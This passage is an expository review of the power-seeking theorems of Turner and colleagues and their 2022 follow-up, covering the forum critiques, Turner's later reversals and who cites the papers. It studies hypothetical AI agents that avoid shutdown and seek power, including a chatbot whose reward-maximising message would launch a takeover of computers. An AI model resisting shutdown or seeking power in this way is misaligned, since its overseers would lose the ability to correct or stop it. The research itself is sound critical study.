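The follow-up proves that more symmetry in an environment makes the majority larger, a question Turner and colleagues left open in 2021. Suppose an agent that maximises its long-run average reward can stay forever in one particular state or in any of n others. Of the reward functions in an orbit that don't rate these two choices equally, at least n in every n + 1 favour staying in one of the n others. In a small environment from the 2021 paper, the guaranteed share of reward functions that make it optimal to avoid a dead end rises from a half to three-quarters. With 500 times as many options on one side, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour that side.

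The theorem guarantees only whole-number ratios. When a set of three options is compared with a set of two, it shows only that at least as many reward functions favour the set of three as favour the set of two. Turner and Tadepalli leave the natural ratio, one and a half times as many, as a conjecture.

The 2022 paper also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once. This figure deserves some suspicion because, like the 2021 result about shutdown, it depends on what the modeller counts as a separate state. If the model distinguishes as many ways of being dead as of being alive, then n, the minimum ratio of reward functions that favour survival to those that favour immediate death, shrinks, although the game is the same.

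There is also a limit on combining these comparisons. As a reader pointed out to Turner online, they can run in a circle. Suppose a procedure has three settings and gives three outcomes these probabilities:

| Outcome | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Q | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| R | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

P is more likely than Q in two settings out of three, Q is more likely than R in two, and R is more likely than P in two. So "most settings favour this over that" doesn't always rank the options, just as majority votes between pairs of candidates don't always produce a winner. The procedures the paper analyses may well avoid such cycles, but the definition of retargetability doesn't rule them out.

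### Which procedures qualify

Most of the effort is in showing that particular procedures are retargetable. The broadest result covers any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities, including optimal choosers, satisficers and random choosers. It requires that the larger set contain n copies of the smaller one, and that the swaps between copies leave the whole menu of options unchanged.

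An agent that always picks the outcome it values least also favours the larger set in most settings. In the example with four outcomes, shutdown is worth least in six settings, and one of the other three outcomes is worth least in 18. A Boltzmann-rational agent, a common model of imperfect decisions, picks an option worth u with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where the temperature T sets how random the choice is. At T = 1, it picks shutdown 98% of the time when shutdown is worth 10, so six settings again favour shutdown and 18 favour the larger set. At T = 10, that chance is only 39%, and all 24 settings favour the larger set.

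The follow-up shows that neither satisficers nor quantilizers avoid the tendency to seek power just by optimising less. A satisficer stops at "good enough", so one might hope that it would have less reason to resist shutdown. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser, ranks the options by utility and picks at random from the top fraction.

For quantilizers, though, the proof assumes that all options are equally likely before the ranking. Quantilizers are usually built to keep an agent close to some trusted pattern of behaviour, which makes some options much likelier than others from the start. If that pattern gives shutdown a 90% chance, a quantilizer that accepts the whole range of options picks shutdown 90% of the time, whatever the options' utilities. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to cases where every option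 in the larger set starts out at least as likely as any in the smaller one, but that would still exclude this quantilizer.

The paper's example of a procedure that isn't retargetable is a "stubborn" chooser, which picks immediate death whatever its parameter is. A chooser that always picks survival satisfies the definition, because no setting favours death and so there is nothing to redirect. The random chooser qualifies for the same reason. Retargetability from A to B therefore rules out a built-in preference for A strong enough to persist through the swaps. Despite its name, it doesn't imply that anyone can steer the procedure.

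The parameter needn't represent a goal either. In another example, it is a number from 1 to 6, and the player dies only if the number is 1. This decision-maker is retargetable, and five of its six settings lead to survival.

The follow-up drops the assumption that policies are optimal, but like the 2021 theorems, its results about particular procedures still rely on one set of options containing exact copies of another.

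### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

The paper's extended example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is notoriously hard for learning algorithms because the player has to do a lot before receiving any reward. At the start, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump.

Turner and Tadepalli use these five actions to show that the theorem's prediction depends on whether the parameter assigns values to actions or to final outcomes. Suppose the player dies unless it starts by going down, which isn't true of the actual game. If the parameter assigns a value to each action, most settings make the player choose one of the four fatal actions. If it assigns a value to each final outcome, most settings make the player go down and live, because many outcomes require survival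 and few don't.

The same theorem therefore predicts opposite behaviour for two procedures in the same game. To predict that a procedure will preserve itself, one has to know both that it is retargetable and that its settings apply to long-term outcomes. The paper acknowledges this and lists retargetability over actions among the situations where its results are less concerning. It adds that such procedures are also less useful, since people usually want agents that achieve things.

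Despite the word "power" in the title, Theorem 3.6 compares two sets of options and doesn't use POWER, the measure from the 2021 paper. Turner and Tadepalli connect the larger set to power by intuition. They reason that Pac-Man can reach the larger set only by staying alive, and that a live player has more options than a dead one. This is reasonable for Pac-Man, but the four possible first moves in the example are also a larger set than one, and nobody would call jumping seeking power. Anyone applying the theorem has to argue separately that the larger set is the one that requires power.

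### The argument about leaving the first room

In Montezuma's Revenge, leaving the first room stands in for seeking power. The argument starts with an idealised player and becomes less rigorous as it moves to trained ones.

The idealised player receives reward only for what is on the screen at step 1,000, and always reaches the best screen available. Far more screens are reachable by leaving the room than by staying, since the player can see other rooms, score more points and carry more things. If L screens require leaving and S don't, the player leaves for at least n times as many reward functions as it stays for, where n is L/S rounded down. The paper calls n large but doesn't calculate it. The player could also leave, come back and end up with a screen it could have reached by staying, but that only adds to the cases of leaving, so the conclusion still holds.

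This first step allows a reward function to assign any number to any screen. Almost all such functions would look like random noise, and no one would write one. The next step is more realistic, because the reward depends only on the player's final inventory, with one weight for each of the four kinds of item. A player who stays in the first room can end up with a key or nothing, while a player who leaves can end up with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. The key's weight can be swapped with any of the other three. The proof's conclusion, for positive weights, is that at least three times as many settings of the weights favour leaving as staying.

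Both steps assume a player that finds the best result by exhaustive search. The paper's only complete proof about learning covers a much simpler problem. An algorithm has 100 trials to find which of five actions gives the highest reward, and each action always gives the same reward. The algorithm usually repeats the best action it knows, but with probability ε (epsilon) it tries another one at random. After the trials, it settles on the action that gave the highest reward. The proof shows that the chance of finding the best action is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100 and treats this bound as close to 1. The bound is about 92% at ε = 0.1, which is enough for the argument, but only 22% at ε = 0.01, so the proof needs the assumption that the algorithm explores a reasonable amount.

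Turner and Tadepalli give an informal argument about learning in the game itself. They start with DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015 that scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in published experiments. The first item is a key in the first room, which the player needs to get out. DQN never reached the key, so it never received any reward, and changing what the items are worth would not have changed what it learned. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from other people's scores, but the inference is convincing.

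Next they imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. Every item has a different positive weight. If the trained player stays in the first room, they reason, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights would make the player leave to get the sword. The algorithm is retargetable because it has explored enough to know where the sword is.

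As the paper describes the game, a player that explores the extra rooms can finish with both the sword and the key. With positive weights, two items are worth more than one, so a player that maximised its reward would leave the first room whichever item was worth more. The swap matters only if the player has learned to fetch either item but not both, or if some items have negative weights. The conclusion still holds, but in the case described the player leaves because leaving earns more reward for any positive weights, so the counting argument isn't needed.

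The paper then extends the reasoning to Go-Explore, an algorithm that had recently solved the game. Go-Explore finds many more of the possible inventories and stores how to return to them, so it is probably even more retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli reason about training but trained no agents for the paper. They assume that the algorithm finds the items, remembers the way and produces a player that goes after whatever the weights favour. The rest of the argument consists of exchanging weights. An experiment could check the assumptions by taking four different weights, training an agent on each of their 24 orderings and counting how many agents leave the room.

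### From the game to trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli claimed more broadly that better learning algorithms are more retargetable, so sufficiently capable ones will tend to train agents that seek power. In their example, the only reward in Montezuma's Revenge is for being in the starting position, so any sensible algorithm learns to stay there. If we move the reward to the end of the game, a weak algorithm fails to reach it, while a strong one learns to finish the game. They argued that agents in 2022 were harmless in this respect only because they couldn't learn such long sequences of actions.

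A useful training method does seem to need the ability to produce many different behaviours. The implications for real agents are less clear, because the majority is still a count over rearrangements of the settings, and developers don't choose settings by picking a rearrangement at random.

The arXiv and proceedings versions of the paper handle the last step differently. In the arXiv version, Turner and Tadepalli suppose that training produces an agent that capably optimises its specified reward function, so changing the reward function changes the agent's goal. They predict power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". In the proceedings version, they label the step as speculation. A highly capable agent may have its own internally represented goals, and different rewards may train different goals into it, much as changing a person's reward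 circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. The agent then needn't care about reward, but different rewards must still lead to different goals in a sufficiently orderly way for the swaps to work. Nobody had shown that they do, and Turner and Tadepalli don't claim otherwise.

The other assumption the paper set out to remove was full observability. Theorem 3.6 doesn't refer to states or observations, so in that sense it doesn't need the agent to see everything. But in the proceedings version, the authors acknowledge that they don't yet see how to apply the theorem to, for example, partially observable environments with infinitely many states. They also conjecture that a procedure that gradually approaches one with a tendency will show the same tendency after some finite time. This would connect algorithms that are still learning with the optimal policies they approach, but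 it too remains unproved.

The discussion ends with cases where the results don't apply or aren't worrying. One is an agent that shares human interests, such as a mapmaking robot when people want it to protect itself from deactivation. Another is an agent whose decision-making isn't retargetable.

### Acceptance and revisions

NeurIPS accepted the follow-up as a poster for its 2022 main conference, whereas the 2021 paper was a spotlight. The follow-up's reviews and scores were not available, so it is unclear what the reviewers thought of its novelty, realism or use of the word "power". Turner and Tadepalli thank the anonymous reviewers in the acknowledgments but don't mention any particular change.

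Turner and Tadepalli argue that the follow-up is novel because the 2021 results are the special case in which the procedure is optimal and n is 1. This is fair, and the general version is also easier to understand because it separates the counting from the details of Markov decision processes, though the mathematical idea is still the swap from the 2021 paper.

The abstract changed after an earlier version of the paper appeared as the fifth chapter of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to the earlier abstract, the real world is not fully observable, "nor will agents be perfectly optimal". In the final abstract, trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal".

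The earlier phrase could describe agents that are very close to optimal, so a reader might expect the 2021 theorems to hold approximately for them. The final phrase allows for agents that are far from optimal. It also specifies that reward is what they may fail to optimise, so it can include an agent that is very good at pursuing something else. A footnote in the final paper makes the same point by citing an essay Turner published that year, in which he argues that reward shapes what an agent learns without necessarily becoming its goal. That essay is a more likely source of the new wording than any known reviewer comment.

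The warning in the final abstract is also about "retargetable training procedures", while the earlier version had "highly retargetable". The new wording matches the theorem's minimum condition, but the old wording was arguably more informative, since a barely retargetable procedure may produce only a tie.

The revision did not change two other sentences in the abstract that could have been improved. The abstract still opens by referring to "the objectives we specify for them", which has the same problem here as in the 2021 abstract. It also summarises the 2021 result as holding "in fully observable environments", without the condition that the environment contain the right symmetries. The body of the proceedings version includes that condition, but a reader who stops at the abstract would think the earlier theorems cover far more environments than they do.

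## What did forum critics, and later the lead author, object to?

People were already worried about readers who stop at the abstract in 2021, when the first paper was being debated in long comment threads on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Turner had presented the theory there in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), which originally claimed, without qualification, that optimal policies tend to seek power. Turner had to correct the post early on, after Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the paper, and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that it misinterpreted one of the underlying results. Turner later added a counterexample in which an agent chooses between a dead end and a state that leaves one more choice. When the random rewards are skewed towards high values, the dead end can be the better choice about 91%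 of the time.

The most persistent critic posted as Ofer and is almost certainly Ofer Givoli, whom Turner thanks for comments on the post's first version. About a year after the post appeared, Givoli wrote that the paper was still unclear after hours of reading, and worried about relying on it under outside scrutiny. Turner replied that the paper had received two very positive NeurIPS reviews and one very negative one, evidently for an earlier submission. The negative review had identified real shortcomings, which Turner said the group had since fixed, without saying what they were.

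### A car on a one-way street

By the summer of 2021, Givoli had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions, and had counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in it. Givoli didn't expect the theorems to hold everywhere, but complained that the June version gave no reasonably simple description of the environments where they do hold, and no reason why results about those environments are useful. Givoli therefore advised against using the paper for outreach, even if a major conference accepted it, and against citing it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Givoli also thought the paper didn't formalise the instrumental convergence thesis, because the thesis covers several shared intermediate goals and the paper dealt with only one, survival.

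Givoli's counterexample was a car on a one-way street. At each of the first four positions, the car can stay for good or drive on to the next, and it can never go back. The fifth position is the end of the road and stands for shutdown. With independent uniform rewards and a fully patient agent, the numbers are:

| Position | POWER | Share of reward functions for which driving on is best |
|---|---|---|
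| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | – |

At the first three positions, driving on is best for most reward functions, yet it always lowers POWER because the car can't return to the parking place it passes. Givoli asked which of the paper's conditions the street example fails to meet, since the abstract seemed to imply the opposite result.

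Turner answered that the theorem about where agents end up still holds. For four-fifths of reward functions the car parks somewhere before the end of the road, and for the other fifth it goes on to shutdown. But this result can't be extended to individual moves, because the rule that the group later added for doing so requires the moves to lead to separate sets of destinations. Here the sets overlap, since the car can wait and still reach anything it could reach by driving on now.

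The street example doesn't contradict the theorems, but it does contradict a natural reading of the paper's title, that agents tend to seek power at every step. The example is less favourable to Turner at the fourth position, where shutdown is the only other place to go. The vote there is tied, so agents have no tendency to avoid the final step.

Givoli's next example was a game of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost moves at random. Because the screen includes the ghosts' positions, a player who survives this turn can't be certain of ending on any particular screen, while a player who dies now gets one screen for certain. Swapping states can only turn a certain outcome into another certain outcome, so the surviving branch contains no copy of the dying one, and the theorem doesn't apply.

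Outcomes that might happen by chance don't help the agent in the way that outcomes it can choose do. Suppose that going left leads to shutdown, while going right leads to end state B or C on the toss of a coin. Two of the three end states give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If shutdown gives 0, going right is better. If B or C gives 0, shutdown is better, because it gives 1 for certain and going right gives only 1/2 on average. So two of the three arrangements favour shutdown, although there are more end states on the right.

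Turner defended the theorems' scope mainly with examples. In the tic-tac-toe example from *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the agent plays a fixed opponent and every final board has a random reward. At one point, one move continues the game and keeps five final boards possible, while each of the other moves ends the game immediately. Continuing is best for half of the reward functions, and each alternative is best for a tenth. Turner also cited SafeLife, a much more chaotic test environment, but conceded that the theorems fit this one only loosely. Asked again why such environments matter, Turner compared the theory to a hammer that its owner uses regularly, and said that other people found it useful too.

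That is some evidence, but it isn't the description Givoli asked for. Another reader came closer, suggesting a search for a state where one action gives access to everything another action does, and more. For the broader theorem, only the final patterns have to match. This description is short and roughly right, apart from the overlap problem on the one-way street.

Turner agreed that nobody should cite the paper as a proof of a core argument about AI risk. But Turner thought a warning against this had been useful for a much earlier version, and that the new one had enough caveats: "At some point, you're hedging too much." Givoli thought the title could still mislead, and noted that a prominent sceptic of AI risk arguments had apparently read an earlier version as a formalisation of the instrumental convergence thesis.

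### Unrolling an environment into a tree

Another of Givoli's objections involves adding a log of all the agent's past actions to any environment with the same number of actions in every state. The log affects nothing else, but it becomes part of the state, so two histories that used to lead to the same state now lead to different ones. The map of the environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across the new states, every state has the same POWER.

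The simple fork shows how this happens. Going left leads to shutdown, with a POWER of 1/2, and going right leads to a junction with two end states, with a POWER of 2/3. If the model also includes a log with room for two more button presses, each "up" or "down", a live agent can produce four different logs. An agent in shutdown can also produce four, because the model still gives it the two buttons and the log records its presses, even though they do nothing else. If each log counts as a separate end state with its own reward, both sides have a POWER of 4/5, the average of the largest of four uniform draws.

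Givoli thought it absurd that adding a logger could make the instrumental convergence thesis stop applying. If a capable agent has reason to take over the world, it surely still has that reason when a small device is recording its actions.

Turner accepted the mathematics and agreed that most reward functions over the unrolled states give no reason to avoid shutdown, but replied that these are different goals from the original ones. A reward function from the original fork depends on the world and ignores the log, so it gives all four logs that follow shutdown the same reward. If we carry only those functions over to the tree, they favour the same actions as before. The uniform distribution over the tree adds an enormous number of goals that people rarely have, which concern the log itself, such as having a dead agent's buttons pressed in the order up, down.

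Turner also objected that the logger was supernatural, because it goes on recording the agent's choices after something has blown the agent up. An ordinary security camera couldn't do that. Givoli answered that the log may be there without anyone adding it. In a deterministic world whose laws also run backwards, the present state fixes the past, so in principle one could work out the agent's earlier actions from the positions of the atoms. (This fails where two different actions have exactly the same effect.)

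Their disagreement became clearer when they discussed a sales chatbot. They imagined that its chosen text simply appears in a physically detailed world, and that nothing can stop it from appearing. Turner argued that such an agent can't gain or lose any ability to act, so most reward functions give it no reason to prefer one kind of message. Givoli was thinking of a particular reward function, the amount the customer pays. Under it, a message that started a takeover of the world's computers might bring in more money than honest selling, in which case the optimal policy would send it. Turner replied that this was only one reward function, while his claim was about most of them. Givoli proposed instead weighting reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, with simple ones presumably more likely. Turner had no objection in principle, since POWER works with any distribution,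 but doubted that this would produce a tendency in the chatbot example.

By then, both had stopped relying on the plain count, which again depends on what the modeller treats as a separate state. Turner's reply preserves the result for goals that ignore the log, but only by considering which goals people are likely to give an agent.

### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought that studying optimal policies was a mistake from the start. If we judge humans by reproductive success, the optimal policy is whatever arrangement of neurons best achieves it, and a person with that brain would probably be born knowing vast amounts. None of this helps predict how people behave. Ngo also admitted to knowing almost nothing about the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft, but was still confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, wasn't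 going to take over the world.

Turner pointed out that people train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, but conceded in a footnote that the proofs cover only simple methods that store a separate table entry for each state, which nobody uses for serious tasks. Turner's main defence was that it makes sense to start with a simplified model and add realism later, as one might start with a spherical cow to study how cows roll downhill. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite mass, so the model predicted that it would swallow the hill. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation. It would already contain the best action for every situation, which is different from having the skill to work those actions out.

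Turner's best reply didn't assume perfect optimality. He argued that, for a random reward function, people can usually think of a better plan than being switched off, so a system smarter than people should be able to as well, even if it is far from optimal. This is a good answer to the complaint that real agents are imperfect, and Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorems later formalized a similar argument.

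But that argument doesn't address Ngo's other worry, which was about the goals an agent learns. A trained agent acts on the goals it has acquired, and these may look nothing like the reward function. Perhaps gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, easily produces agents that follow rules but rarely produces agents that plan towards outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then score well without having a reason to resist shutdown. Turner agreed that this was important, but still thought the idealised theory helped.

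### Why the count is not a probability

Givoli's question about likely goals and Ngo's about learned ones both matter for estimating the chance that the next trained system will seek power. To calculate it, we would have to add up the following product over every possible reward function R:

P(the designers choose R) × P(the trained agent seeks power, given R)

The theorems don't provide either number. Counting the members of an orbit treats them all as equally likely choices, but they may not be, according to a footnote in the 2021 paper. The 2021 theorems also replace the second number with whether seeking power is optimal for R.

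In the fork with three end states, one of which has a reward of 1, avoiding shutdown is optimal for two of the three possible placements of the reward. But two-thirds is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal. That probability is 10% if designers put the reward on shutdown with probability 90%, and 100% if they never put it there.

A commenter on the later work gave a more extreme case. An agent can stop or continue at each of a million steps, and each possible reward function rewards stopping at exactly one of them. At step 436, 999,564 reward functions favour continuing and one favours stopping. (The rest rewarded stopping earlier and no longer matter.) But a designer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can write that one function, however many others favour continuing. The same commenter observed that adding a few atoms to a room multiplies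 the number of states it can be in, and nobody expects a robot to prefer the room for that reason.

This doesn't show that power-seeking is unlikely. Designers mostly want machines to do things, and a machine usually has to be running to do them, so the probability might well be higher than the count suggests. But the reason would then be what designers want and what training produces, and it would hold even if the count had the opposite result.

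*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* offers a partial answer by analogy. Suppose you had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings usually makes your computer blow up and kill you. You would want to understand what causes the explosion before typing your thesis, even though a thesis isn't a random string. That seems right for somebody who knows nothing else about computers, and it is a fair argument for caution. But it doesn't give the chance that typing the thesis is fatal, and it gets weaker as we learn what particular strings do. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines the theorems' limits from a philosophical perspective.

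### What reward does during training

Turner eventually concluded that the deeper mistake was to treat reward as the agent's goal at all. He made this argument in a 2022 essay titled "Reward is not the optimization target."

In one common family of training methods, the network takes an action, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make that action more or less likely in similar situations. The reward is a number the program uses to set the direction and size of the adjustment. The network doesn't have to represent the reward or pursue it, and there may be no reward signal after training ends.

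Suppose a network can press one of four buttons, with rewards of 1, 2, 50 and 100. It starts with a 49.9% chance of pressing each of the first two and a 0.1% chance of pressing each of the others. The optimal policy is to press the fourth. But over 100 training rounds, there is roughly an 82% chance that the network never presses the third or fourth button, so their rewards never affect its training. The theorems rely on swapping rewards. If we swap the 50 and the 100 here, the optimal policy switches from the fourth button to the third, but a network that never tried either comes out of training exactly the same.

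More exploration would solve that problem, which is also why Turner and Tadepalli expected better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. But it wouldn't help if every coin in training lay at the right-hand end of a corridor, because a network that goes for coins and a network that goes right would earn the same reward in every round. Although the reward function is defined in terms of coins, the training rewards can't determine which of the two the network learns. That has to depend on something else, such as the network's architecture or the order in which it learns things.

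The 2021 theorems treat the reward function as the goal and describe the best ways to achieve it. If training instead produces an agent that moves to the right, the theorems may be correct without applying to that agent. The essay leaves open the possibility that some networks come to care about reward, or about something close to what their designers meant to reward, but argues that this needs separate evidence.

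### How Turner's position changed

Turner doubted reward maximisation as a design before the paper's acceptance. In a September 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner called objective maximisation an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the alignment properties we want, and gave the power-seeking theorems as a reason not to build agents that maximise an objective. Whether training with reward produces such agents was a separate question, which later became the main one.

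In 2022, on finishing a doctorate that included both lines of work, Turner wrote that proving new theorems had been a comfortable way to avoid less well-defined problems. Turner thought it would have been better to stop working on power-seeking much earlier, and regretted worrying so much about being defensible against criticism. Turner was still proud of both papers, and said that instrumental convergence had been a mystery in 2019 and no longer was.

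In January 2023, Turner and colleagues posted a tenth version of the 2021 paper on arXiv. In the accompanying comment, they say they added a warning that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from the policies that training produces in practice. This goes well beyond their earlier caveat that learned policies are rarely optimal. In the published version, they also wrote that the field aims to improve learned policies towards optimality, which suggests that progress will close the gap, but a qualitative difference might remain. They did not change the abstract, so the new warning is easy to miss.

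On 16 May 2023 Turner added a notice to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner warned that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do and would probably harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed the 2022 essay. Turner referred readers to the follow-up paper, thinking it treated reward functions more realistically, and planned to add the warning to related posts.

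Turner also went back to the exchange with Ngo and conceded that Ngo had been "very right". Turner called failing to listen a serious error that had made Turner's work much less impactful.

Turner made the harshest comments in October 2024, looking back on both papers. Turner was proud to have proved 281 theorems for the thesis, but thought the papers showed a loud confusion typical of LessWrong around 2018, because they treated reward as the agent's goal. Turner sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are practically useful for forecasting whether reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents.

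That would be an unusual reason for a retraction, since Turner has never said that the published theorems are false. Turner has also been less consistent about the follow-up than about the first paper, recommending it as more realistic in the 2023 notice but including both papers in the 2024 complaint. Both views have some merit, because Theorem 3.6 doesn't need reward to be the goal, but several of the paper's arguments about training do depend on changes in reward redirecting what the agent ends up pursuing.

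### The case that the theorems still tell us something

When Turner conceded to Ngo, he still thought the theorems could be applied to goals inside the agent. Suppose training produces an agent that plans using its own model of the world and its own ranking of the outcomes in that model. Rearranging that ranking then plays the same role as rearranging rewards in the original theorems, so if most outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, most rankings favour staying on. The difference between reward and goals is then no longer a problem. But someone still has to show that the agent plans this way, and counting rankings still doesn't give the probability that a trained agent will favour staying on, because training is much more likely to produce some internal goals than others.

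John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who reviewed the 2019 post about a year later, thought it had found a basically correct notion of power and shown that instrumental convergence is likely under a wide range of conditions. But Wentworth objected that the model treats the whole world as a single state with no parts, which makes it hard to talk about resources or about several agents competing for them. In a strategy game, units and buildings come and go, but over long periods a few resource counts determine most of what a player can do, so any player who wants to influence the distant future will compete for those resources. Wentworth wanted a theory that started from this feature of the world, and expected it to agree with POWER in the end.

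Turner accepted the criticism and compared the theorems to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which use the number of elements in a group to constrain its internal structure. The Sylow theorems are true and useful even if nobody knows that number for a particular group. Similarly, the power-seeking theorems show what follows if an environment has certain symmetries, and somebody else may have to find out whether it does. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it is less help to a person who wants to know about a real machine.

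Another reviewer of the post argued that even if the formalism had a critical flaw, being able to find it would be a big step forward. The later debate partly supports this. Omohundro's informal argument had left it unclear what kind of agent its conclusion applied to. Once there were theorems, Givoli could point to overlapping destinations and random ghosts, and Ngo to the assumption of optimality.

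One commenter suggested presenting the same proofs as evidence that optimal agents avoid irreversible changes, which sounds good for safety, and suspected that many readers would then have felt reassured. Turner agreed that the theorems shouldn't change people's minds too much, mainly because they concern optimal policies. But Turner also pointed out that an agent moving through a branching tree may prefer the branch with the most endings, yet have no options left when it reaches one. The commenter proposed changing the tree so that exactly one branch allows the agent to turn back, and expected that branch to be the most popular.

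## Do the citations come mainly from safety researchers or from mainstream reinforcement learning?

Other people kept citing the two papers after Turner had second thoughts about them. Nearly all the new works that cited them in 2025 and 2026 are about the risks of AI. Citations from mainstream reinforcement learning are much harder to find, even though the theorems use that field's standard model and NeurIPS listed the 2021 paper under it. Only one clear case turned up, a paper that first appeared in July 2021, before NeurIPS had made its decision.

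### Counting the citations

Current citation totals for the two papers were not available, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown by field. The 2021 paper is also unusually easy to miscount because other papers cite it under different dates. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) cites it as a 2019 preprint. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites the 2021 proceedings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) dates it to January, the month of its tenth version, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) lists it as "2023a". An index that doesn't match these references to the same work will split the citations between several records.

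The choice of index could also change the total a lot, because much of the writing that cites the theorems circulates as preprints. Google Scholar counts preprints, theses and other documents it finds on the web, while indexes built from publishers' records mostly count journal articles and conference papers. An index would normally count overlapping works separately, such as Thorstad's 2024 working paper on the theorems and Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which covers much of the same material.

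### Twelve citing works, sorted by subject

A small sample gives a rough idea of who cites the two papers. It contains twelve works that cite at least one of them, excluding Turner's own later work and counting Thorstad once. Most came from searching arXiv for the papers' titles.

Citing papers are classified here by subject and venue, not by their authors' employer. Preprints are classified by subject alone. A paper on whether AI agents would seek power counts as safety research even if its authors work at a reinforcement learning lab. A paper on training agents to do well at tasks counts as mainstream reinforcement learning even if its introduction mentions safety.

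| Group | Works |
|---|---|
| AI safety and governance | 7 |
| Philosophy | 3 |
| Mainstream reinforcement learning | 1 |
| Other | 1 |

Among the safety papers, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) builds on a theorem from the follow-up. The others are *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, *Take Goodhart Seriously*, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) and *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is about human override of AI systems. The philosophical citations come from Thorstad, from Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and from *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The mainstream reinforcement learning citation comes from Franzmeyer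 and colleagues.

The work in the "other" group is *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), which studies Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent meant to handle any computable environment. It cites Turner and colleagues as an example of the view that power-seeking is purely instrumental, and argues that power-seeking can also come from an agent's built-in drive to explore. It doesn't use any of their theorems or calculate POWER. It could count as safety research because it ends by discussing how power-seeking might conflict with human interests, or as mainstream theory because its mathematics is about reinforcement learning.

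The safety and philosophy categories also overlap, because all three philosophical works are about whether AI systems would seek power or resist shutdown. If we sorted by topic instead of discipline, at least ten of the twelve would be about AI risk. Franzmeyer and colleagues discuss value alignment in their introduction, so a stricter definition of mainstream would exclude their paper and leave the mainstream group empty.

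The true ratio could be very different from seven to one. Searching for the titles favours safety papers, because the words in them appear mostly in writing about AI risk, while a robotics paper that cites a theorem once in its bibliography is easy to miss. The sample also contains only twelve works. Even in a random sample of that size, finding one mainstream paper would be compatible with a true mainstream share anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%.

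Eight of the twelve papers date from 2025 or 2026, so Turner's public warning in 2023 didn't end interest in the theorems. Some of those who cite them know that he changed his mind. *The Veto Variable*, for instance, reports his argument that trained policies don't optimise reward.

### The one clear mainstream case

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted to train an agent to help another agent without knowing its goal. Their helper never sees the reward of the other agent, the "leader", but learns to give it more choices by increasing the variety of states it can reach. In one small grid world, the leader wants an apple on the far side of a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Standing on the switch lets the leader reach more of the grid, so the helper has a reason to do it without knowing about the apple.

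They tested this in three environments. The helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. In some cases, though, maximising the leader's choices produced poor behaviour.

Franzmeyer and colleagues use Proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open, to explain why having choices should be useful to an agent whose goal is unknown. If most reward functions favour the action with the wider set of futures, then giving an agent more futures will probably help it, whatever its goal. The tendency to keep options open was a reason to worry about machines in Omohundro's essay and the debate that followed, but Franzmeyer and colleagues treat it as a reason to think that machines can be helpful.

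In summarizing the proposition, they mistakenly write that the action with the narrower set of futures is more likely to be optimal. In the next sentence, they conclude that an optimal agent will choose the wider set. This has the right direction but is too strong, since the proposition covers most reward functions, not all, and allows ties. They correct for this a little later by saying that there is no guarantee for any one policy.

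They describe POWER but don't calculate it. Their main measure, "entropic choice", is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the leader's state n steps from now. This differs from what the theorems are about, and the difference matters when the environment is random. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the leader enters end state B or C. Entropic choice is then one bit, as if the leader could choose between the two, even though it has no control over which one it enters. As the earlier coin-toss example showed, an agent can be better off with a single certain outcome than with a gamble between two, for most arrangements of the rewards.

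Franzmeyer and colleagues give the equation that explains the problem. For a leader that follows its own policy,

empowerment = entropic choice − the randomness that remains once we know the leader's actions

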